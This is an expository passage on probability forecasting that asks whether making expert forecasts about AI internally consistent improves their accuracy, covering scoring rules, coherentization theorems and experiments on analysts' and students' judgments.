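# Does Making Expert AI Forecasts Internally Consistent Make Them More Accurate?

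## What consistency, accuracy and confidence mean in a probability forecast

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number from 0% to 100%. Discussion of future AI relies heavily on such forecasts, usually from experts, because nobody can look up when machines will match human workers. The experts' answers often contradict one another. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers in October 2023 when unaided machines would outperform human workers at everything. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was about every task, but not until 2116 when it was about every occupation, although the two events look nearly the same.

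If the two descriptions refer to the same event, at least one date has to change. An analyst could remove the contradiction by moving both dates to 2047, to 2116, or to some year in between. None of these changes adds information about AI, so the new date isn't obviously better. Whether it is depends on what "better" means, and people tend to confuse three qualities of a forecast: consistency (whether it fits the forecaster's other answers), accuracy (whether it comes close to what happens), and confidence (how strongly it favors one answer).

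### Consistency: how the numbers fit each other

A set of forecasts is consistent, or "coherent" as researchers usually say, when it obeys the rules of probability. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) treat a forecast as a list of numbers, one for each event. They call the list coherent if a single assignment of probability to all the ways the world could turn out reproduces every number on it. Consistency therefore depends on how the numbers relate to each other, so a single probability for one uncertain event is always consistent, however unreasonable it is.

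Under the sum rule, the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other and together cover every possibility must add up to 100%. A researcher who gives 30% to human-level AI arriving before 2040 and 40% to its arriving between 2040 and 2070 must give 30% to "later, or never". The rule also implies that an event cannot be more probable than a broader event that includes it. The survey answers appear to break this second requirement, since machines that can do every task could presumably do every job made up of those tasks.

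A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another happens. It equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the given event. If there is a 40% chance that some company builds an AI system that can copy itself, and a 10% chance that a company builds one and loses control of it, then the chance of losing control if one is built is 10/40, or 25%.

The chain rule runs the same arithmetic in the other direction and extends it to any number of steps:

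P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If, to use invented figures, there is a 40% chance that a company builds the system, a 25% chance that it loses control if it does, and a 20% chance that the loss of control does lasting damage if it happens, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 2%. Each number after the first must assume that all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities instead gives the right answer only if the steps are independent, which is rarely true of steps in one scenario.

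### Accuracy: how the numbers fit the world

Measuring accuracy requires outcomes and a rule for scoring the gap between them and the forecasts. The most common rule comes from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The score is the squared difference between each possible outcome's forecast probability and its result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), summed over all possible outcomes and averaged over all occasions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong gets the worst possible score, 2. Many later researchers count only the event itself and leave out its complement, which halves the score on a yes-or-no question, so a 0.25 in one paper can equal a 0.50 in another.

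Brier illustrated the rule with ten forecasts of rain that scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best by saying 30% every time, for a score of 0.42.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Predd and colleagues give the example of a person who believes an event is 60% likely. Saying 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24, and exaggerating to 65% raises it to 0.2425. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, the same exaggeration would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so the forecaster would have a reason to exaggerate. Scoring rules that reward people for stating exactly what they believe, such as the Brier score, are called "proper".

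Calibration is one component of accuracy, and the easiest to check by eye. Under the standard definition, given in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, about 30% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 30% probability happen in the long run, and likewise for other probabilities. Judging calibration therefore takes a long series of forecasts. Brier gave a series of 85 rain forecasts that were poorly calibrated. When the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

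A forecaster can be well calibrated without much skill. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts are little help in deciding which days to carry an umbrella.

### Confidence: how far the numbers go

The umbrella case lacks confidence, which for a single event means distance from 50% and for a date or a quantity means a narrow range. A steady 30% is a little way from 50%, but it gets no further away on days when the clouds are black. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call narrowness "sharpness". Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration depends on both the forecasts and the events. Anyone can make a forecast sharper without learning anything new about the event, so they propose looking for the sharpest forecasts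 among those that are calibrated. They simulated 10,000 rounds of forecasting in which one imaginary forecaster knew the current state of the weather and another gave the same wide range every time. Both passed the standard check for calibration about equally well.

The Brier score penalizes both too much confidence and too little. For events that happen 70% of the time, scoring only the event itself, a forecast of 70% gets an average penalty of 0.21, compared with about 0.27 for a forecast of 95% and about 0.23 for 55%. Moving a forecast away from 50% therefore helps if it was too timid and hurts if it wasn't, and you can't tell which from the forecast alone.

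### How the qualities come apart

Suppose two people forecast whether event A will happen, and it does. Forecaster X had said 10% for A and 90% for not-A. These sum to 100%, so X is consistent. Forecaster Y had said 80% for A and 40% for not-A, which sum to 120%, so Y is inconsistent.

| | Said for A | Said for not-A | Penalty for A | Penalty for not-A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (consistent) | 10% | 90% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
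| Y (inconsistent) | 80% | 40% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Brier's original formula assumes probabilities that sum to 1, so strictly it can't score Y's pair. Predd and colleagues add up a penalty for each event, which works for any list of numbers. By this measure, Y's inconsistent pair scores much better than X's consistent one, because X's was badly wrong.

A single outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If A had not happened, X would have scored 0.02 and Y 1.00. Consistency alone does not determine who scores better in either case. Judging who is the better forecaster takes a long run of questions. Over such a run, one might still expect consistent people to score better, because anyone who knew the correct probabilities would state numbers that obey the rules.

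The evidence on people is mixed but leans toward a link between consistency and accuracy (which psychologists call "correspondence"). Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, note that most earlier studies found only weak links. They gave reasoning problems to undergraduates, ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, the top 2% in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters tied or beat the other groups on the tests of consistency. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, wrote that more consistent forecasts tend to be more accurate.

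This finding is about who forecasts well. A person who reasons carefully probably produces numbers that are both more consistent and closer to the truth. Adjusting a careless person's numbers until they add up may not help as much, because the adjustment doesn't add careful reasoning.

People can also become more confident without learning anything new. Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, ran ten experiments in which people estimated things like football scores or other people's tastes. In one experiment, 1,816 participants estimated what percentage of survey respondents would, for example, prefer Thanksgiving to Christmas. Some also assigned probabilities to ten ranges of possible answers, from 0–10% to 91–100%. Everyone then said how likely their own estimate was to be within five percentage points of the truth. Those who had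 filled in the ranges, whether before or after making their estimate, gave likelihoods about 4 to 5 percentage points higher than the others, but their estimates were no more accurate.

Hu and Simmons had expected that distributing probabilities across every possible answer would make people less confident, because it ought to remind them that they might be wrong. Earlier researchers had found that the exercise led people to give wider ranges. Hu and Simmons suspect that some people put a little probability in every box merely because the box was there, and they think the exercise mostly reinforces what people already believed. In some of the ten experiments, confidence did not change. The design also did not isolate the effect of requiring probabilities to add up to 100. The software in the football experiments enforced this rule, but the comparison groups never distributed any probabilities,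 so the extra confidence may come from distributing them rather than from the rule.

An older result suggests that agreement can raise people's confidence even when it doesn't improve their accuracy. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) had people predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that all the tests predicted grades equally well, but that one pair was highly correlated and the other uncorrelated. The uncorrelated pair allows better predictions because its tests don't repeat the same information, but participants were more confident when they used the correlated pair, whose scores tended to agree. Agreement between test scores differs from obeying the rules of probability, so the result applies to forecasts only by analogy. In three studies reported in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*,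 Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) found that extra information also raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

### Three ways to change a forecast

Forecasters and the people who collect their answers have three main ways of dealing with numbers that look wrong.

Coherentization replaces an inconsistent set of probabilities with the nearest consistent set. For example, Y's 80% and 40% would become 70% and 30%. This changes the numbers but not the evidence behind them. A related method, coherence weighting, keeps each person's numbers unchanged but gives more weight in the group average to people whose answers were more consistent. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* describes an experiment that used both methods.

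In decomposition, a forecaster estimates the probabilities of several conditional steps and multiplies them by the chain rule, instead of making one overall judgment. The event is the same, and the forecaster starts with the same knowledge, although thinking about each step may bring something to mind. The product is consistent with the step estimates by construction, but it may be inconsistent with the probability the forecaster would have given if asked directly.

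Extremizing uses a formula to move the average of several people's probabilities further from 50% on the same side, so that 70% might become 80%. A similar correction can work on individuals. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy (2018)* cites work by Mandel and Barnes, who found intelligence analysts underconfident and removed much of the bias by making their forecasts more extreme. Extremizing doesn't enforce consistency and can break it. If three rival outcomes have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, moving each one further from 50% lowers all three, so they add up to less than 100%.

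For each operation, we need to know whether it makes forecasts more accurate and whether it moves them in a predictable direction, such as toward lower risks or later dates. Accuracy is hard to test on AI forecasts because a Brier score requires an outcome and most of the events lie in the future, so the evidence has to come mainly from other subjects, where the outcomes are already known. Direction is easier to test, because an experimenter can ask one group for a direct estimate and another for estimates of the steps, then compare the totals without waiting for the outcome. If the totals differ reliably, part of the gap between two published estimates of AI risk may come from how the question was asked.

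## What correcting inconsistent probabilities guarantees, and what it does not

Suppose events A and B cannot both happen, and a forecaster gives A a 60% chance, B a 50% chance, and a 70% chance that one or the other happens. The last number should equal the sum of the first two, which is 110%. At least one of the three is wrong, but we can't tell which from the numbers.

Coherentization changes all of them a little. The psychologist Daniel Osherson and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi proposed it under the name "coherent approximation principle", and Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, found a fast way to compute it. Given stated probabilities q₁, q₂, …, qₙ, the analyst looks for the consistent probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ that make this sum as small as possible:

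(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²

The square root of the sum is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two lists.

In the example, the stated probabilities violate the sum rule by 40 percentage points. The correction with the smallest sum of squared changes splits the 40 points equally, because squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones. A and B each drop by 13.3 points and "A or B" rises by 13.3, which gives 46.7%, 36.7% and 83.3%. The squared changes add up to 0.053, compared with 0.16 if only B changed, falling to 10%.

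The same method works for a panel. The analyst puts everyone's forecasts into one list and finds the nearest consistent set. If all the panelists are consistent and answer the same questions, the result is their simple average. This is hard to compute, since 30 yes-or-no events can combine in more than a billion ways. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues corrected small groups of related forecasts one at a time, such as those for an event and its negation, and repeated the process until the numbers settled. On 1,598 forecasts about stocks, this took about ten seconds, while an earlier program took hours.

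### Why the summed score cannot get worse

The forecaster's three numbers are the coordinates of a point in a cube with one axis per event. Each event has the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so every possible outcome is a corner of the cube. The corner is (1, 0, 1) if A happens, (0, 1, 1) if B happens, and (0, 0, 0) if neither does. The other five corners are impossible. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that the consistent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the possible corners, where the weights are the probabilities of the outcomes. Here these averages form a triangle, and the forecast (0.6, 0.5, 0.7) is not on it.

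The summed Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner that comes true. To correct the forecast, the analyst drops a perpendicular onto the triangle. The stated point, the corrected point and any one of the corners then make a right-angled triangle, so Pythagoras's theorem applies:

(stated to corner)² = (stated to corrected)² + (corrected to corner)²

The first term on the right is the 0.053 from above. The penalty therefore falls by 0.053 whichever corner comes true.

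| What happens | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | Penalty for "A or B" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 → 0.28 | 0.25 → 0.13 | 0.09 → 0.03 | 0.500 → 0.447 |
| B | 0.36 → 0.22 | 0.25 → 0.40 | 0.09 → 0.03 | 0.700 → 0.647 |
| Neither | 0.36 → 0.22 | 0.25 → 0.13 | 0.49 → 0.69 | 1.100 → 1.047 |

The gain can be larger in some outcomes than in others. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a judge who assigns 95% to one event, 0% to another, and 60% to both happening together. The nearest consistent probabilities are 95%, 30% and 30%. The consistent forecasts now form a solid with four faces, and the nearest point lies on one of them. The three corners of that face again make right angles, so the gain there is 0.18, the squared distance moved. The fourth corner, where the second event happens without the first, makes an obtuse angle, and the gain there is 0.78. The gain is therefore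 at least the squared distance moved.

In 2007, Predd and colleagues proved the general result for every proper scoring rule. For any inconsistent forecast, some consistent forecast has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. If a forecast is already consistent, no other forecast does at least as well in every outcome. Mathematicians call a forecast "dominated" if another forecast beats it in every outcome.

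The proof uses the same geometric argument but replaces squared distance with a distance defined by the scoring rule, which is the extra penalty a person should expect for announcing q when the right probability is p. For the Brier score, that distance is the squared gap between p and q. The set of consistent forecasts is convex (the average of any two consistent forecasts is also consistent), so an inequality like Pythagoras's holds for the other distances too.

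### The sum improves, but one answer may not

In each row of the table, one penalty goes up. If A happens, the penalty on the forecast for A alone rises from 0.16 to 0.28, because the correction lowers that forecast from 60% to 46.7%, which wrongly makes A less likely than not.

No other correction would avoid this. A single probability is always consistent, so by the second half of the theorem, any change to the forecast for A makes it more accurate if A turns out one way and less accurate if it turns out the other. An analyst who cares mostly about A can give its error more weight. If A counts ten times as much, the correction gives 58.1%, 31.0% and 89.0%, and the guarantee applies to the score weighted that way. The forecast for A still gets a little worse if A happens.

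The correction also has no general tendency to make forecasts bolder or more timid, unlike extremizing, which moves them away from 50%. The probability of A fell from 60% to below 50% but ended up closer to 50%, while the probability of "A or B" rose from 70% to 83.3%, farther from 50%.

For a panel, scores are summed over people as well as questions. Reconciling the panelists' probabilities with one another improves the average panelist's score on the questions he or she answered, but it can make a well-informed expert's probabilities worse.

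The corrected numbers also depend on which questions the analyst asked. Suppose the forecaster had also put the chance of neither event at 30%. This repeats the 70% in other words, but it adds a fourth number to the list, and the nearest consistent set now has A at 44%, B at 34% and "A or B" at 78%. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, regard this as a defect when the numbers come from several experts who are each consistent. They propose measures of disagreement that stay the same however an expert phrases the same information.

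### Small probabilities

Squared distance counts a change of two percentage points the same everywhere on the scale. Suppose a forecaster thinks a disaster could happen in two mutually exclusive ways, gives them probabilities of 1% and 2%, and puts the total at 9%, six points more than their sum. The nearest consistent set raises each part by two points and lowers the total by two, giving 3%, 4% and 7%. The total has fallen by less than a quarter, but the first part has tripled, with no evidence except that the original numbers didn't add up.

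The correction can instead use odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so that 1% is odds of 1 to 99. This version matches the logarithmic scoring rule, which is also proper. That rule's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is very large for a forecaster who was nearly certain and wrong. Hess and Levine show that when exactly one of a set of outcomes must occur, this correction multiplies the odds of every outcome by the same factor. By similar algebra, with two parts and a total, it multiplies the odds of both parts by one factor and divides the odds of the total by that factor. Here the factor is about 1.78.

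| | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Nearest by squared distance | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| Nearest by log-score distance | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5.3% |

The log-odds correction keeps the second part about twice as likely as the first, but it lowers the total much more. Improvement "whatever happens" is guaranteed only for the score that the analyst chose in advance. If no disaster happens, which is by far the most likely outcome, the squared-distance correction worsens the summed log score from 0.125 to 0.144. If the first kind of disaster happens, the log-odds correction worsens the summed Brier score from 1.81 to 1.86.

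The choice of correction method can change the result a lot. Hess and Levine use an example in which someone assigns 10%, 60% and 99% to three rival outcomes. The log-odds correction changes these to 1%, 11% and 89%. Minimizing squared distance gives 0%, 30.5% and 69.5%, which makes the outcome first given 10% impossible. A third method, which swaps the roles of the stated and corrected numbers in the log-score distance, gives 4%, 30% and 66%.

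The best method depends on how the numbers went wrong. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues point out that the squared-distance answer is the most likely set of consistent probabilities if each stated number is a consistent one plus random noise of the same size everywhere. Hess and Levine show that the third method gives the most likely set if each number is a frequency observed in a series of independent trials (equally long series, in the unweighted version). Neither assumption fits an expert's guess about a rare disaster very well. Nobody has observed a series of trials, and an error of two percentage points, which would be trivial at 50%, could turn 1% into 3%.

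### Chains of conditional probabilities

Many estimates of AI risk break a forecast into steps, such as the probability of A, of B given A, and of C given both. A forecaster can give each step any probability from 0% to 100% without contradiction. The forecast becomes inconsistent only if the forecaster also directly estimates the probability that all three happen, and that estimate differs from the product of the steps.

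De Finetti defined probabilities as the prices at which a person would buy or sell bets, and inconsistent probabilities as prices that let someone else make a guaranteed profit. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2023), in *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals*, explain how he handled conditional probabilities. A ticket on "B given A" pays a dollar if A and B both happen and nothing if A happens without B. If A doesn't happen, the buyer gets the price back.

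Suppose a forecaster gives 50% for A, 50% for B given A, and 50% for both, although the first two imply 25% for both. A trader can then make 25 cents whatever happens, using tickets that pay $1 if the event occurs. The trader buys half a ticket on A for 25 cents and a ticket on B given A for 50 cents, and sells the forecaster a ticket on both for 50 cents, spending 25 cents net. If A doesn't happen, the trader gets back the 50 cents paid for the ticket on B given A. If A happens without B, the half ticket pays 50 cents. If both happen, the half ticket still pays 50 cents, and the $1 from the ticket on B given A covers the $1 owed to the forecaster.

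*Quasi Conjunction, Quasi Disjunction, T-norms and T-conorms* (2013) gives a similar rule for scoring, which counts the squared error of a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true.

The problem is that changing the forecast also moves the points that represent the outcomes. As *Quasi Conjunction, Quasi Disjunction, T-norms and T-conorms* shows, these points depend on the forecast because a conditional forecast whose condition fails keeps its stated value as its coordinate.

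The set of consistent forecasts also changes shape, from the flat triangle given by the sum rule to a curved sheet when one number must be the product of two others. The forecasts (100%, 100%, 100%) and (0%, 0%, 0%) are both consistent, but the point halfway between them, (50%, 50%, 50%), is not, because 50% times 50% is 25%.

Part of the guarantee still holds. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2011), in *Coherent conditional probabilities and proper scoring rules*, extended the result on dominated forecasts to conditional probabilities, so some other set of forecasts still beats any inconsistent set. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2009), in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, also start from de Finetti's pairing of the gambling argument with a scoring argument, which covers conditional probabilities too. However, the nearest consistent set no longer necessarily beats the inconsistent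 one.

For the forecaster with three 50s, the nearest consistent set is about 59%, 59% and 34.8%, which raises the summed penalty from 0.750 to 0.762 if both events happen. The set 60%, 60% and 36% is very slightly further away, but it lowers the penalty in all three outcomes: from 0.50 to 0.49 if A fails, from 0.75 to 0.65 if A happens without B, and from 0.75 to 0.73 if both happen. An analyst who simply minimizes the distance will therefore miss this safe correction.

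The nearest consistent set of probabilities may not be unique. When two steps and the total can all be adjusted, there is only one, but there can be two if an analyst trusts the forecaster's direct estimate of the total and adjusts only the steps. For example, if the forecaster gives 90% for each of two steps and 8% for the whole chain, two corrections tie for nearest: 80% followed by 10%, and 10% followed by 80%. They differ on which step is unlikely, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either.

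In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues claim a unique correction and guaranteed improvement only for linear constraints, meaning those built from addition and subtraction. They believed they were the first to apply the principle to conditional probabilities with nonlinear constraints. To keep the problem manageable, they corrected the conditional and unconditional judgments separately, using a numerical search. Accuracy improved in their experiments, but the theorem for linear constraints does not guarantee that improvement. Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari (2010), in *Correction of incoherent conditional probability assessments*, measure how far a set of conditional probabilities lies from the ordinary probability distributions that could apply to the same events. Baioletti and Capotorti (2023), in *A further step for efficient corrections of inconsistent probabilistic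 data sets*, reduce the memory that such corrections need.

### The accuracy argument for consistency

Philosophers have used the theorem to argue that people ought to be consistent in the first place. De Finetti's bets show that inconsistency can cost money, but that may not matter to someone who never bets. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce defended consistency on the basis of accuracy alone. An argument of this kind, with the theorem of Predd and colleagues as its mathematical step, runs as follows.

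1. Probabilities should be as close as possible to the truth, which is 1 for events that happen and 0 for events that don't.
2. A proper scoring rule is the right way to measure that closeness.
3. Every inconsistent set of probabilities has a consistent rival that scores better in every possible outcome, and no consistent set has a rival that does at least as well in every outcome.
4. It is irrational to keep a set of probabilities when some rival is certain to be closer to the truth and nothing beats that rival in the same way.

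According to *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020), writers on accuracy conclude, roughly, that inconsistent probabilities are irrational.

The guarantee depends heavily on the choice of scoring rule. Suppose exactly one of three events must occur, and the penalty for each is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not) instead of the squared difference. Forecasting one third for each event is consistent and always gives a total penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or about 1.33. Forecasting 0% for all three is inconsistent but always gives a lower total, 1. Defenders answer that the absolute difference is a bad measure because it rewards people for exaggerating. A critic can reply that a proper scoring rule is by definition one under which anyone with consistent probabilities expects them to score best, so the argument has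 favored such probabilities from the start. The assumption that the score adds up a separate penalty for each event matters less, since *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) reaches the same kind of result under much weaker conditions.

Even if every premise holds, the argument does not show which consistent forecast is best. Predd and colleagues consider a person who gives 95% to an event and 55% to a broader event that includes it. They show that changing these to 60% and 90%, respectively, would give a better score in every outcome. Changing both to 75%, the nearest consistent pair, would also score better in every outcome. Of the two replacements, 60% and 90% scores better if only the broader event happens, and 75% for both scores better otherwise.

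The best correction may not be one that is guaranteed to score better than the original forecasts. Suppose the forecaster who said 60%, 50% and 70% reached the 60% and the 70% through careful work but wrote 50% by mistake instead of 10%. The right correction is then 60%, 10% and 70%. If B happens, this set has a summed penalty of 1.26, against 0.70 for the inconsistent original, so it isn't guaranteed to score better. The reason to prefer it is what the forecaster knows about B, which an analyst can learn only by asking.

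## Experiments that corrected inconsistent judgments

When the consistency rules involve only addition, moving a forecaster's numbers to the nearest consistent set always improves the summed Brier score. The size of the gain depends on how wrong the numbers were and in what way, so it has to be measured. Researchers have also tested whether the gain depends on forecasters knowing anything, and whether people who contradict themselves less should get more weight in a group average.

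### Fifty analysts and four tribes

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem with a calculable answer. In an invented region, the Acanda tribe makes up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts read how common twelve traits were in each tribe (for example, 10% of the Acanda and 90% of the Dengo are under 40) and which of the traits a detained person had. They then gave the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe.

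Half of the analysts, picked at random, had just taken a course in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses and used it on the task. In this technique, which intelligence agencies recommend, the analyst rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis and favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The other half used any method they liked.

The detainee belonged to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. On average they added up to 154% in the control group and 177% in the group that used the technique. The analysts also judged whether the detainee came from one of the two hostile tribes or one of the two friendly ones, and those two probabilities added up to an average of 98% and 95% in the same groups. Analysts seem to have followed the rule that probabilities add up to 100% when there were two options but not when there were four.

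Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives 8% for the Acanda, 15% for the Bango, 46% for the Conda and 31% for the Dengo. The researchers scored each analyst by mean absolute error, the average gap between the stated and calculated probabilities. The analysts' average error was 0.23, or 23 percentage points. Coherentization reduced it to 0.15, and averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, 61% below the original error.

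These gains are large, but the researchers also tested the correction on 10,000 randomly drawn sets of four probabilities. Coherentization reduced the error of these random numbers from 0.33 to 0.21, about the same proportional reduction as in the analysts' error.

Random numbers improve because, like the analysts' numbers, they are too high. Four numbers drawn at random between 0% and 100% add up to 200% on average. When the total is too high, coherentization subtracts the same amount from each number, unless that would push one below zero. The average control analyst's total was 54 points too high, so each number dropped by 13 or 14 points. If the right answers add up to 100%, numbers that also add up to 100% can't be too high on average, so the correction removes this part of the error completely. That part accounted for half of the error in the control group and 73% in the group that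 used the technique. After the correction, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

The correction can't help an analyst who has the wrong tribe on top. Suppose one analyst gives the four tribes 30%, 40%, 60% and 50%, in the order above. Subtracting 20 points from each reduces the average error from 20 points to 3.5. Another analyst gives the same numbers in reverse, 50%, 60%, 40% and 30%, and the same subtraction leaves the average error at 23.5 points. (The squared error does fall, as the theorem requires.)

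Most of the real analysts were fairly close to the second case. The correlation between their ranking of the tribes and the correct ranking averaged only 0.24 in the control group and 0.29 in the other group. Ignoring all the evidence and answering 25% for every tribe would have given an error of 0.135, lower than the average analyst's error after the correction. Copying the four population shares would have given an error of about 0.095, nearly as low as that of the corrected average of all 50 analysts.

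Averaging the analysts' judgments drew out more of what they knew than correcting their inconsistencies did. Larger groups ranked the tribes more accurately, while averaging random numbers never improved the ranking. But most of the reduction in error came from the first three analysts, and averaging random numbers produced a similar reduction, so much of it came only from noise cancelling out.

The researchers also tried coherence weighting. They measured each analyst's inconsistency as the distance d between the stated numbers and the nearest consistent set, and weighted the analyst by e^(−5d). A fully consistent analyst gets a weight of 1, while one who answers 50% for all four tribes (d = 0.5) gets about 0.08. The weighted average did slightly worse than the plain average of the corrected numbers.

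All of these errors are measured against a calculated answer, since the detainee did not exist. The calculation assumes that the twelve traits are independent within each tribe, which the problem did not state. The experiment also used only one problem, with one set of right answers. Dividing each number by the total gave an error of 0.13, slightly lower than the 0.15 from the nearest consistent set, but Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami warn that a single problem can't settle which correction is better.

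### Giving consistent people more weight

Earlier studies had tested coherence weighting on forecasts of events that, unlike the tribe problem, had real outcomes. Predd and colleagues (2008) used forecasts about sports and the economy, and Wang and colleagues (2011) used forecasts about a US presidential election. According to Mellers and colleagues, such weighting improved accuracy by more than 30% over a simple average in this line of research. Part of that gain may come from correcting the forecasts rather than from weighting the forecasters.

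In 2013 Karvetski and three colleagues, including Mandel, used general knowledge instead. According to Collins and colleagues, 58 psychology undergraduates gave four probabilities on each of 60 topics, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. In one experiment, 30 students saw the related statements separated by all the other topics. In the other, 28 students saw them one after another. Correcting the probabilities made them more accurate, and weighting the corrected probabilities by consistency improved accuracy substantially further.

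The experiment in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019), by Fan, Budescu and two colleagues, covered both forecasts and events with known probabilities. People estimated some probabilities directly and, for others, judged how likely one event was relative to another. Adjusting the judgments to make them consistent improved accuracy in every case. Coherence weighting also helped, but the gain varied with the method and was larger on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. People were about equally overconfident with both types of question.

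Collins and colleagues reanalyzed the 2013 data to find out why weighting works. They drew groups of up to 100 students at random from the sample, with repeats, 1,000 times for each experiment. They tried three weighting formulas, each at three strengths. They compared the weighted averages with plain averages of the same corrected numbers, so any difference was due to the weights. Weighting reduced the mean absolute error by 21.4% in the best of many combinations tried on one set of data, so a new panel would probably gain less.

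They think weighting can work in two ways, which they call the diagnostic and causal routes.

In the diagnostic route, consistency is a sign that someone knows the answer. A student who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will give him 100%, Aldrin 0%, and "one of the two" 100%. Those numbers add up even if the student has never heard of the sum rule. A student who is guessing has to remember earlier answers to stay consistent, which is hard when 60 questions separate them. As this would predict, weighting worked better when the related statements were far apart. An organizer who wants to identify a panel's knowledgeable members should therefore make consistency harder, for example by spacing related questions apart, and correct the numbers afterwards.

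The evidence for the causal route, in which consistent reasoning produces the right answer, comes from four experiments by Wu and colleagues (2017). In them, 2,858 people answered questions about two species of turtle on an invented island. Some participants were told how common each species was and how often each carried certain genes, and had to work out, for example, how likely a turtle with a given gene was to belong to one species. The question contained all the information they needed, so anyone who applied Bayes' theorem correctly was both consistent and accurate. In the best case, weighting reduced error by 38.0%.

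If making people more consistent makes them more accurate, teaching them the rules of probability could also help. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested 43 trainee analysts before and immediately after a short lesson on drawing problems as trees of counts (of 1,000 women, 10 have the disease, 8 of those test positive, and so on). After the lesson, their probabilities were closer to the values given by Bayes' theorem and more often added up to 100%. The trainees also judged which of two categories a person belonged to. The share whose choices matched their own probabilities in all eight problems rose from 53% before the lesson to 83% after it. Some of the gain may come from practice, because the same people took both tests.

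In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), 227 Canadians with university degrees judged two competing hypotheses in six criminal cases, using evidence of varying reliability. Those who used the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique were no more consistent than those who used none.

### What heavy weighting does to confidence

When Collins and colleagues penalized inconsistency very strongly, the group average on the general knowledge questions often matched the probabilities of people who were "coherent and certain", which were at or near 0% or 100%. They compare this to extremizing. The strong penalty usually helped because most of the consistent and certain students were right, but when such a student was wrong, the average was badly wrong too.

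Their measure of accuracy may overstate this effect. They used the absolute difference between forecast and truth, which rewards exaggerated forecasts, so a method that pushes a group toward certainty will tend to score better. The original 2013 study used the Brier score and still found a gain, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole effect.

People can also be consistent without knowing anything about the subject. For example, someone who answers 50% to a statement and 50% to its opposite obeys the sum rule. Karvetski and his colleagues got better results when they left that pair of statements out of the measure of consistency. Across three of the turtle experiments, four participants answered 50% to everything, and the formula rated them as highly consistent. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, so under the strongest weighting the average got slightly worse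 as the group grew from 25 to 100.

A less demanding method would be to test experts' consistency on some questions and use the result to weight their answers to others. In the general knowledge data, Collins and colleagues weighted each student's answer on one topic by the student's consistency on the other 59. The gains were small when related statements were far apart and almost zero when they were together. The method worked better in the turtle experiments, presumably because every question required the same skill.

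Neither route obviously applies to long-range forecasts about AI. Some undergraduates know who first walked on the moon, but no panelist knows when machines will outperform all workers, so someone who is consistent and certain about the date may just be overconfident. There is also no table of statistics from which a careful reasoner could calculate it. Collins and colleagues expect forecasting to involve some of both routes, since a forecaster needs relevant facts and the ability to combine them. That is plausible for an election a few months away, where some people have followed the polls more closely than others.

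### Are consistent people more accurate?

Weighting people's judgments by their consistency makes sense only if more consistent people tend to be more accurate. In studies from 1987 to 1994, George Wright and colleagues found no reliable correlation between consistency and accuracy among people with different levels of expertise.

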